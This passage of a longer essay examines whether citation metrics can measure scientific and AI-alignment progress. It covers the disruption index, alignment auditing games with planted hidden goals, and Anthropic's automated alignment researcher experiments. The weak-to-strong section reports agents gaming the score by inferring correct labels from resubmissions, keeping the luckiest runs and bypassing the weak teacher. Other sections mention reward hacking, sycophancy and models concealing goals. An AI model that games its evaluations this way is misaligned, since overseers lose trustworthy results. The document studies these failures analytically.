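Experts agreed with the index much more closely in a 2019 survey by Wu's group. Twenty scholars from several countries nominated papers in their own fields as disruptive or consolidating, giving 190 responses in all. The papers they called disruptive averaged 0.21 on the index, and those they called consolidating averaged −0.011.

Lin and colleagues summarise the agreement as an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.83. This means that if one paper is drawn at random from those the experts called disruptive and another from those they called consolidating, the index gives the disruptive paper the higher score about five times out of six. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect index would give 1.

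That is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The interviewers had shown respondents example papers of each kind, which may have steered them towards papers with similar citation patterns. Respondents also named clear cases at both extremes, whereas someone looking for breakthroughs has to pick them out from many ordinary papers.

For the 2026 study *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, Leibel, Tekles and colleagues used a survey in which researchers at Norwegian institutions rated their own papers from 2015 to 2018 and said whether they considered each one "groundbreaking". Each researcher rated one highly cited paper, one with a middling number of citations and one with few. The final sample contained 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who called 327 of the papers groundbreaking.

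The analysis compared papers by the same author, so the results don't depend on some people rating their own work more highly than others do. It also adjusted for discipline, year, type of contribution and number of references. Groundbreaking papers scored 0.0026 lower than the rest on the basic index (p = 0.039). On the version that requires five shared references, they scored 0.0016 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.264). Both differences are tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, although half of all the papers scored between −0.005 and 0. When Leibel and colleagues kept only the papers with the most complete data, the groundbreaking ones scored lower on both versions.

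Authors aren't neutral judges, and the survey left them to decide what "groundbreaking" meant. They also answered in early 2022, three to seven years after publication, when a Nobel committee would barely have begun considering the work. The mismatch might come from the authors' misjudgments as much as from flaws in the index.

But there is reason to expect a mismatch even if the authors judged well. An earlier study examined 335 papers featured in *Science*'s Breakthrough of the Year. According to Leibel and colleagues, 77% addressed a known question and fitted existing theory, and only 11% challenged earlier work. When a breakthrough extends earlier work, later authors have good reason to cite both, which increases B.

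The disruption index can also give high scores to papers that displaced nothing. A biologist who uses a statistics program will cite the program but not the mathematics behind it, which raises the program's score. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) found that about 74% of the citations that count as disruptive come from authors who cite a paper without its references or any of the work that followed it. They propose a "foundation index", which measures how often authors cite a paper alongside later work that builds on it. This index identifies Nobel papers better than the disruption index does.

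The evidence for the new index includes the same prizes, though. If the prizes are poor labels for breakthroughs, an index that matches them more closely isn't much of an improvement.

### Hindsight bias

One reason to distrust late labels is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. He told some readers that one of the endings had really happened, varying which one, and told the others nothing about the outcome. Then he asked everyone how likely each ending had been.

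People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had heard, even when it was false. Hearing the ending also changed which details in the account they thought mattered. When Fischhoff asked people in a second experiment to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still overestimated how much they would have known.

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tried the same thing with scientific research. They described experiments with two possible outcomes. Some participants learned the result of the first trial and estimated how likely further trials were to repeat it. Others didn't know the result and made the same estimate for each possible result. Those who knew the result were more confident that it would repeat. The gap narrowed when they also had to explain how the opposite result could have happened.

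An editor with hindsight bias may still choose the right milestone papers, but will overestimate how easily a competent physicist in 1985 could have seen that a new paper was important. The same bias can mislead a funder who wants to spot the next breakthrough early. If she studies old prizewinners, she will find signs of greatness in all of them, including some that nobody would have noticed without knowing the outcome. She can guard against this by having people write down their forecasts before the results arrive.

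### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Even people who agree on which inventions succeeded can disagree about which research deserves the credit. Two American studies from the 1960s are the classic example. In Project Hindsight, reported in 1966, the US Department of Defense traced about twenty weapons systems back to the research that had made them possible, mostly over the previous twenty years. It found around 700 important steps. About nine in ten were advances in technology, and only 0.3% were basic research done without a use in mind.

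Two years later, a study called TRACES reached the opposite conclusion. The research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology carried it out for the National Science Foundation. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder, back about fifty years. Roughly 70% of the important steps were research done without any application in mind. That research peaked between twenty and thirty years before the innovation, so a study that went back only twenty years would have missed much of it.

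The two studies differed in more than the period they covered. Weapons may depend less on recent basic science than medicines do, and researchers on each project had to decide what counted as a step. The National Science Foundation also had an interest in the result, since it exists largely to fund basic research. But the general finding that a discovery can take many years to reach technology has held up. Winnink and colleagues list both studies among several that found this.

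### Errors that resemble hindsight bias

Project Hindsight's main weakness was that it didn't look back far enough, rather than hindsight bias. Its researchers could still have missed a discovery from 1930 even if they had judged perfectly what was predictable in 1950.

Delayed recognition causes a similar problem for citation measures. Some papers, which scientometricians call "sleeping beauties", go almost unnoticed for years before other scientists take them up. Anyone who scores such a paper too early will underrate it, even if they avoid hindsight bias. The score of a paper that people notice quickly may also take a long time to settle. Leibel and Bornmann report that the disruption score of Sumio Iijima's 1991 paper on carbon nanotubes still hadn't settled after fifteen years.

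Survivorship bias is another source of error. Project Hindsight and TRACES both began with successful innovations and worked backwards, so neither counted the research that led nowhere. Even if 70% of the steps behind five successes were basic research, a government couldn't infer what share of basic research leads to innovations. It could be half or one project in ten thousand. The Nobel studies are better because they compare winners with ordinary papers, but good journals had accepted those papers, so the comparison still leaves out projects that failed before anyone wrote them up.

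Validation can also be circular if the measure has already influenced the label it is tested against. Editors choosing milestone papers, for example, can look up each paper's citation count. Leibel and Bornmann found that high citation counts go with prizes and milestone status in every study that checked. That may be because citations track quality or because judges take citations into account. Researchers can't tell which from the correlation alone, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. They would need judges who hadn't seen the citation counts, which is hard to arrange for famous physics papers.

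### Why late labels may still be the best ones

Later judges also have evidence that earlier judges lacked. In 1947, the physicist Philip Wallace calculated what properties a single layer of carbon atoms should have. Nobody could test his prediction until 2004, when Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated the material, now known as graphene. They won the Nobel Prize in 2010. A physicist in 1950 might have admired Wallace's mathematics, but couldn't have known whether anyone would ever make the material it described.

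Fischhoff's experiments don't undermine a Nobel committee's judgment that a piece of work was important. His participants all read the same account, and some were also told the ending, which gave them no better grounds than the others for saying what had been predictable. A Nobel committee has more evidence, because other laboratories have repeated the experiments and tried to use the result. Even if the committee is right that the work was important, it may be wrong to think that its importance was obvious from the start.

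Late labels can be a fair test of an early measure if the measure uses only information available at the time. Most studies of the disruption index don't meet this condition, because they count citations that arrived long after publication. Leibel and Bornmann found only one study that properly tested whether a measure of this family could predict anything. That study used a citation-based measure to predict which papers would end up among the most cited.

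Winnink and colleagues did impose a time limit. They ran five search algorithms on papers from 1990 to 1994, using only citations from the first two or three years, and then checked which of the flagged papers later proved important. The algorithms found many promising papers, and a small subset became breakthroughs by the researchers' standards. Those standards included Nobel Prizes but also a place among the hundred most cited papers ever, so part of this check was circular too. They write that whether an early find is a breakthrough "remains a matter of opinion" and needs confirmation from experts in the subject.

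## Can citations track progress in alignment?

Researchers cite AI safety papers about twice as often as AI papers in general. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. They averaged 33 citations each, against 16 for all AI articles. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The safety average had fallen to 28, while the average for all AI articles was still 16.

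Citations per article fell by 15%, more likely because the field had grown than because it had gone backwards. Safety publications rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in the last year, so many articles in the newer set had had little time to collect citations.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly citations are distributed. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives an average of 48 citations for articles with an American author. But 1,643 of those 11,829 articles are in the most-cited tenth of the field, and they average 235. So 14% of the American articles have about two-thirds of the group's citations, and the rest average about 18.

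These figures also cover a field much broader than alignment. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. That includes alignment, but also explaining a model's outputs, coping with noisy data and removing bias. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and a classifier labelled the rest, so ETO calls its numbers estimates. The definition normally excludes research agendas, and a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem is less likely to qualify.

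A high citation count shows that other researchers have noticed a paper, but not that the paper brings a solution closer. They may cite it because they used its data, think it is wrong, or needed a sentence about safety for their introduction.

### What the databases leave out

Much alignment research never appears as a paper. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. Researchers tended to publish applied work on arXiv and theory on the forum. When software sorted the collection into five topics, the largest was theoretical work on the foundations of alignment, with 988 items. A citation database that covers only papers would therefore miss a large part of the field, especially theory.

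The ratio of three posts to one paper somewhat overstates the problem, because a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a typical paper. Kirchner and colleagues also noticed that their count of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 and suspected they had missed some. They trained a classifier to look for more, and when they included the papers it found, the number of papers had grown as fast as the number of posts.

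Leaving out blog posts can reverse a trend in research output. In 2020, Riedel and Deibel compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors assess the organisations that produce it. They found 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020, a drop they couldn't explain. Output rose when they included blog posts, but they had collected the posts too haphazardly to trust that result.

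A few decisions about which papers belong to the field could change which organisation appears to have the most influence. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and left it out if somebody would probably have written it anyway. Its main analysis covered about 360 items from five years, whereas ETO's broader definition produced 45,000 from six. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the database, warn that papers near the boundary, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts. In a comment on the database, one of them called the papers of Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, "very borderline" and doubted that he would include one of them again.

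Searching by hand helps, but doesn't remove the problem. A yearly review of technical AI safety research includes about 700 items from the year to November 2025, chosen by hand from papers, forum posts and researchers' own lists of links. *Methodology* admits that the review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things somebody can already write a paper about. The review mostly left out private documents and chat groups.

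In 2026, a team of doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers. They seriously considered analysing citations too, but couldn't find a sensible way to do it. In a fast-moving field of posts and preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), they saw no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age. They also found citations much harder to interpret than co-authorship.

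### A perfect disruption score by accident

Missing references distort the disruption index even more, because it depends on whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Suppose an alignment paper cites only ten forum posts. Eight later papers cite both the paper and at least one of the posts (B = 8), another eight cite the posts but not the paper (R = 8), and none cites the paper without the posts (F = 0). With complete data, the score is (0 − 8) / (0 + 8 + 8) = −0.5, which indicates that the paper consolidates earlier work.

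Now suppose the database doesn't index the forum. It then lists no references for the paper, so all eight citing papers count towards F and the score is 8 / 8 = 1.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly missing references can distort citation measures. Holst and colleagues reanalysed a well-known study that had found science and technology becoming less disruptive. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from the study's charts, but not from its analysis. In another large database, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references, yet when Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of such papers, 93% did contain references. Once they removed the papers that scored 1, the decline in the disruptiveness of papers almost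 disappeared. They concluded that the original curve had mainly tracked improvements in record-keeping.

Such gaps are common. According to *Dimensions* (2023), about 13 million publications in the Dimensions database have no references because the database never received the necessary data.

The usual remedy, which *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses, is to leave out papers without recorded references. In alignment, this would remove the papers that rely entirely on forum posts, and it wouldn't help when only some of a paper's references are missing. Suppose the paper in the example also makes an incidental reference to a popular machine-learning paper, and 392 other papers cite that paper but none of the eight do. The one recorded reference keeps the example paper in the analysis but lowers its score from the top of the scale to nearly the middle, at 8 / (8 +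 392) = 0.02.

A whole field could shift in the same way. If alignment researchers gradually moved from citing forum posts to citing preprints, their average disruption score would probably fall, even if their research stayed just as original.

### What earns citations

Better databases would fix the missing records, but researchers would still cite papers for reasons that have little to do with solving alignment.

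AdvBench is a list of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether an attack can make a model comply. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, reports that AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, though it is still a preprint. Solanke sees this as a sign of how quickly the field can build on work that nobody has formally reviewed.

AdvBench is very easy to reuse, because anyone with a new attack or defence can download the list, run it and cite the preprint. Some papers probably cite the preprint instead for the method it introduced for generating attacks automatically. Lack of review doesn't make AdvBench bad, and whether such benchmarks measure safety well is a separate question.

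A proof that a whole family of alignment methods cannot work might save the field years, yet it could get fewer citations than a benchmark like AdvBench. If researchers believed the proof, they would stop writing papers about those methods, which are the papers that would have cited it.

Citation counts also depend on the size of the audience. A paper on a topic with a thousand active researchers can collect more citations than an equally good paper on a topic with twenty. Alignment methods that also improve products have the largest audience, because engineers with no interest in alignment will use them. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more closely is useful to anyone building a chatbot, whereas a technique for restraining a system much smarter than its overseers has hardly any users yet.

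Careful work doesn't reliably get more citations either. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) cites studies of four psychology journals and of research on dementia. In both, most measures of how fully a paper reported its methods had almost no correlation with its citation count.

### Why nobody can validate citations in alignment yet

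Perhaps these distortions are small, and citations still track progress fairly well on average. The difficulty is that nobody can find out:

1. To test whether citations track progress, researchers need examples of work that brought the field closer to its goal, and of work that didn't.
2. Alignment researchers have no agreed list of such examples, because nobody has solved the problem and they disagree about what would count as a solution.
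3. So the evidence has to come from fields that do have a list, such as physics and medicine.
4. That evidence applies to alignment only if citations go to the same kinds of work in both places, and checking this would require the missing list.

The last step matters more because citations don't work equally well in every mature field. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citation counts, adjusted for field and year, with expert judgments of 87,739 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. At least two specialists scored each article for originality, significance and rigour.

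The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that citations and experts rank the articles identically. It was highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, lowest in the arts and humanities, and usually in between for engineering and the social sciences. Every area had at least one article among its 25 most cited that did not receive the top score.

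This is good evidence that citations usually carry some information about quality. It doesn't show whether alignment is more like chemistry, where citations carry a lot, or the areas where they carry almost none. Quality is also different from progress towards a goal. An article can be original, rigorous and important to other researchers while following an approach that will eventually fail.

There is also a reason to expect alignment to differ from physics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something, even under pressure. One public demonstration is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but a model that never lies in a thousand tests might still lie later, especially if it can tell when people are testing it.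 So an alignment paper can report excellent results and collect citations for them even though its main claim is false.

Independent checks could correct this, since researchers might stop citing claims that failed. But Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or any other independent test of its central claim. With a sample that small, the true share of papers citing such a test could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person who coded the papers. The measure is also rather unfair, because other teams usually replicate a result after publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. The pilot shows that independent checks before publication are probably uncommon, but it provides little evidence about how many claims other researchers test later.

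Researchers could at least label failures, which would let them test whether citations track how reliable a method is on current models. They could collect defences against attacks, find out which ones somebody later broke, and see whether those had fewer citations than the defences that survived, excluding citations from whoever broke them. The study would be worth doing, but a defence that survived every attack on today's models might still fail on a superintelligence, or have nothing to do with what makes one dangerous.

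So citations may track progress in alignment well, badly or not at all. A funder who relies on them is assuming an answer.

### What publication data can establish

Publication data are much more useful for questions about researchers than for questions about alignment. For example, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how separate two communities are: AI safety researchers, who concentrate on technical guarantees and catastrophic risks, and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together.

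Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community, either safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community were within five links of each other. That share rose to 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the community labels among authors, so the two communities were somewhat more separate than chance would predict.

Their claim that a few people connect the two communities has weaker support. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, but with shuffled labels they still lay on 53%. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few authors have very many collaborators. The size of the divide may also depend on how one treats authors who had used keywords from both fields, who made up just over half of the network.

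Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of who has influenced whom. Their study leaves out preprints and forum posts, but they didn't need to validate a proxy, because a joint paper is itself an instance of collaboration.

Citations can show that a method has spread, whether or not it is any good. For example, a method from one laboratory might start to appear in the reference lists of fifty others. Following those references over time would show how quickly it spread and whether people outside the original school had taken it up.

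Publication counts can also show which topics are neglected. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted generative AI papers from companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 1,272 corporate papers, 255 were about safety and reliability. Most of the companies' effort went into alignment and into testing and evaluation, with little on risks that appear after release and hardly any on the safety of agents. The count excludes research the companies kept private, but it is a reasonable starting point for a funder looking for gaps.

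Similar data can reveal herding, in which researchers crowd into a topic because others are already there. Of the 195 benchmarks, Solanke classes only 7 as popular, and 165 evaluate models only in English. If a thousand papers rely on the same few tests, a flaw in one test affects a large part of the literature.

Somebody still has to decide whether a pattern of neglect or crowding is a mistake. Researchers may ignore a topic because it is unfashionable or because it is hopeless, and they may crowd into another because it is the best one. A funder can use a map of the literature to choose which topics to ask about.

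### Would adoption be a better measure?

Adoption by AI developers may be better evidence of progress than citations. A researcher can cite a method in one sentence, but a company that uses it to train a commercial model has to commit engineers' time and computing power. The company then sees how the method performs across millions of conversations, and has a strong reason to drop it if it makes the model worse.

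Unlike citations, adoption also measures whether a technique has reached the systems people use. Companies have something close to ground truth for this kind of progress, because they can compare how often a model misbehaves with and without the technique.

But measuring how close researchers are to solving alignment requires examples of methods that work on systems more capable than their overseers, and companies don't have those either. Their experience comes from models whose behaviour people can still mostly check.

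A method can also lose its value while companies are still using it. Pachocki says this is happening to OpenAI's practice of reading its models' written reasoning. Counting the companies that use a method would not capture this loss.

Adoption probably also has a stronger commercial bias than citation. Companies have a strong incentive to use a technique that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, but a technique that matters only for a superintelligence adds costs without giving them anything to sell this year. The adoption of negative results is also hard to observe, because a company that accepts a proof that a method is unsafe doesn't use the method, and outsiders rarely find out why.

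The numbers would also be small, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. These companies copy one another and hire one another's staff, so if four of them use a method, one may have judged it independently and the other three copied it. Outsiders often can't tell which methods a company uses.

Recording how long companies keep using a method would be more informative than counting citations. If a technique still reduces misbehaviour after several generations of more capable models, researchers have some evidence that it doesn't stop working as soon as capability rises. They would still have to extrapolate to a system that people can't check, but from a series of results instead of a single one. This would require companies to publish which methods they dropped and why.

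## Should alignment researchers pick a number and try to raise it?

Researchers in much of machine learning already pick a number and try to improve it. People who design new kinds of neural network try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. People who make models run faster measure how much text a model processes per second. These numbers aren't perfect, but researchers in each area broadly agree that improving them is progress, so a newcomer knows what to work on.

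Sam Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) proposes that researchers in one branch of alignment, alignment auditing, pick a number and try to raise it. Marks, who works at Anthropic, thinks the lack of such a number does a lot of damage because new researchers don't know what to do and nobody can tell which approaches are working. In Marks's view, the field defers to a few senior people who disagree with each other, and researchers judge whether a project went well mostly by how other people receive the paper.

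His branch is alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI system for harmful behaviour, goals or tendencies. He proposes that auditing researchers build tools that help an automated auditor find more of the flaws in a standard set of test models.

### How an auditing game works

Marks's number comes from auditing games, in which investigators try to find a flaw that others have planted in a model:

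1. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal. Researchers call this a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.
2. The team gives the model to an auditor without saying what the flaw is.
3. The auditor investigates, for example by questioning the model, searching its training data or examining its internal activity.
4. The auditor reports what seems to be wrong.
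5. The team compares the report with the flaw it planted.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start afresh every time, so researchers can repeat a game hundreds of times with different tools. Suppose an auditor finds the flaw in 30 of 100 games with its usual tools, and in 45 of 100 when it can also compare the model with an earlier version. The comparison tool has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

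Marks contrasts this with the usual way of testing such tools, which is to apply them to a few models and see whether the results look right. Another technique, fuzzing, adds random noise to a model's internal activity to see whether the model reveals something it would normally suppress. Researchers do measure how well fuzzing and similar methods work, but each paper uses its own test, so nobody can tell which method is best. An auditing game would let them compare the methods directly.

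A model organism supplies ground truth because the team knows which flaw it planted. Researchers can check whether the problems an auditor reports in an ordinary model are real, but they can't tell what the auditor missed. In a model organism, they can also tell whether the auditor missed the planted flaw. Training may have introduced other, unintended flaws, and the game's score doesn't reflect whether the auditor finds those.

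### Planted flaws and natural ones

Marks doesn't claim that the metric is ready. In an appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he writes that there was only one good test model for open-ended audits. Anthropic had trained it to do whatever gets high ratings from reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training. It could state this goal but normally kept it hidden. Marks estimated that building it took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, about 30% of which probably went into developing and testing a single training technique. He guessed that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

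Even this model had odd features. Its training data included documents that more or less described the flaw, so an auditor who found one of them would have most of the answer. The researchers also had only one such model, so they used it both to develop their auditor and to test it. Marks considers this bad practice, especially in auditing, where most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis. If the person writing the auditor's instructions knows that the model sabotages the training of its successor, even a slight hint in them could give the answer away.

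More test models would solve these problems, but the models might still be the wrong kind. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented that current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so auditors do very well by provoking them and watching what they do. He doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, tools could score well on the metric but fail on those systems. He also pointed out that a tool might help an AI auditor a lot by making up for a weakness that human auditors don't have.

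Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, doubted that the success rate would rise gradually. He expected most methods to score close to 0% or 100% on a given model organism, and their scores to vary widely between organisms. In AI capabilities research, by contrast, small improvements add up, and a model that improves on one test usually improves on others. Roger thought auditing might end up with a collection of tricks that each find one kind of flaw.

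In that case the average would depend heavily on which flaws the designers had included. Suppose a tool finds every hidden goal but no other kind of flaw. If three of ten test models have hidden goals, it scores 30%. If somebody then adds ten more models with hidden goals, the same tool scores 65%, or 13 out of 20.

Marks himself worries that researchers will develop methods that work only on model organisms. He suggests also testing auditors on flaws that people discovered after a model's release. One example is the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Another is reward hacking in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which found ways to get a high score without doing what the user wanted. These tests would be more realistic, but an AI auditor trained after the discoveries may have seen descriptions of them in its training data. The tests also cover only flaws that somebody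 noticed, while the most worrying flaws are those a system can hide.

### What do Marks and Ngo still disagree about?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron, because great scientific advances introduce new concepts, and there may be no common scale for comparing a theory with the one it replaces. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a set of numbers to improve, Ngo argued, they would not have known which ones would lead to later physics. In astronomy, Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets little better than Ptolemy's, so a score for accuracy would have shown almost no progress in 1543.

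Ngo thinks machine learning researchers already focus too much on raising scores, without developing deep explanations of how their systems think. He sees this as a large part of why alignment is a problem at all. He wants new alignment researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does. He fears they will instead optimise a proxy that somebody else designed, and that is likely to be a bad one because of the nature of the problem. He considers bad metrics worse than none, because they lead people astray.

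He also rejected Marks's list of harms. He thinks new researchers in a confusing field should be unsure what to work on and disagree about which approaches are promising. In his view, they don't need to wait for other people's reactions to a paper, because experiments give them plenty of feedback and good researchers can judge their own work.

Marks strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said the same of badly chosen concrete problems. But he said he had proposed one particular metric, after long thought and several technical advances that made it look feasible, rather than telling everyone to invent metrics. He argued that Ngo's objection applied to any problem chosen in advance, with or without a metric. He added that confusion may be normal in a young field, but an advance that made it easier to see which approaches work would still be good.

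Ngo and Marks agree that a bad metric does harm, but they disagree about whether anybody understands alignment well enough to choose a good one. Ngo thinks the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Predicting what Darwin's theory would explain, for example, was about as hard as coming up with the theory. Marks thinks people can sometimes choose a good metric, and that a critic should say what is wrong with his particular one. Ngo's comments don't do this, although Greenblatt's and Roger's do.

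They also disagree about what to encourage in new researchers. Ngo accepts that some people should do engineering, such as in cybersecurity, but doubts that engineers will get far without a scientific foundation. One commenter repeats Kwa's point that alignment is an engineering project, in which case raising a well-chosen number is much of the job.

Ngo's examples show that a metric can miss a great advance, but not that it would prevent one. In 1905, watchmakers could improve the accuracy of their clocks while Einstein worked out what it means for two clocks to agree. A metric becomes dangerous when hiring and funding depend on it, because people like Einstein then have to work on raising the number instead of pursuing their own questions. Marks's metric seems reasonable for choosing between two auditing tools, where a mistake does little harm. It would be a poor score for the whole field,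 because a training method that prevents flaws would not raise it.

### Performance gap recovered

In 2026, Anthropic had AI systems try to raise alignment scores. The first experiment used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system much more intelligent than they are.

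The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. Ideally the strong model works out what the labels were getting at and does better than its teacher. Researchers measure this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak labels. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The PGR is noisy when the weak supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If the weak supervisor scored 78% instead, a change of one percentage point in the strong model's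 score would move the PGR by 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies used a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

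The copies did better when the researchers gave each one a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without that, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before running a large one.

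The comparison with the humans isn't quite fair, since Claude had many more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and each score gave them some information about the test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, acknowledges that this effectively let the agents tune their methods on the test.

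Some agents worked out the correct labels from their scores. Each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rose. Agents also trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept the luckiest. On mathematics problems, one found it could ignore the weak teacher and pick whichever answer was most common. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected but had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of hours.

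This is a fast case of Goodhart's law, so results on other tasks are more informative than the 0.97. The best method got a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another leading method got 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses from before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, but the half-point gain was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, whereas the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. So one good method failed to transfer, but we don't know whether the best one would have.

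PGR can measure progress on the stand-in problem, but researchers need correct labels to calculate it, which nobody will have for a system whose work people can't check. The student in this experiment also had no aims of its own, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might deliberately exploit its teacher's mistakes.

Anthropic says it chose this problem because it was unusually easy to automate, with a single objective measure of success. It adds that most alignment problems aren't like that. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing having ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If they are right, Ngo's worry about bad metrics becomes more urgent, because a team of AI agents can exploit a bad metric in a few days.

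### Ten failures with known tests

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave Claude a more practical task. It covered ten ways chatbots misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), seeking power and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small, freely available model, aiming to raise its scores on three to five public benchmarks.

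Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't train the model on answers from a stronger one. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

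The score is similar to PGR, but the ceiling is a perfect result. If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the tests.

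According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and they improved results on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so the cleanest check is an automated audit called Petri, where the trained models did better on almost every failure.

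The agents fixed a behaviour when they had to improve several different tests, but when they worked on only one benchmark, they found a narrower fix that didn't generalise. This may be the study's most useful finding for anyone choosing a number to raise.

The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea every time, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. But the people couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them. Claude's result also partly reflects luck, because it was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

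Anthropic's summary also reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, while humans closed 20%. The human figure is the average of six people's ideas. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, so at least one person's idea must have closed more than half of the gap.

Giving Claude a human idea to start from didn't help. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that AI researchers may not need guidance from experienced people, at least on problems like these. But people had already given a lot of guidance by choosing the failures and the benchmarks.

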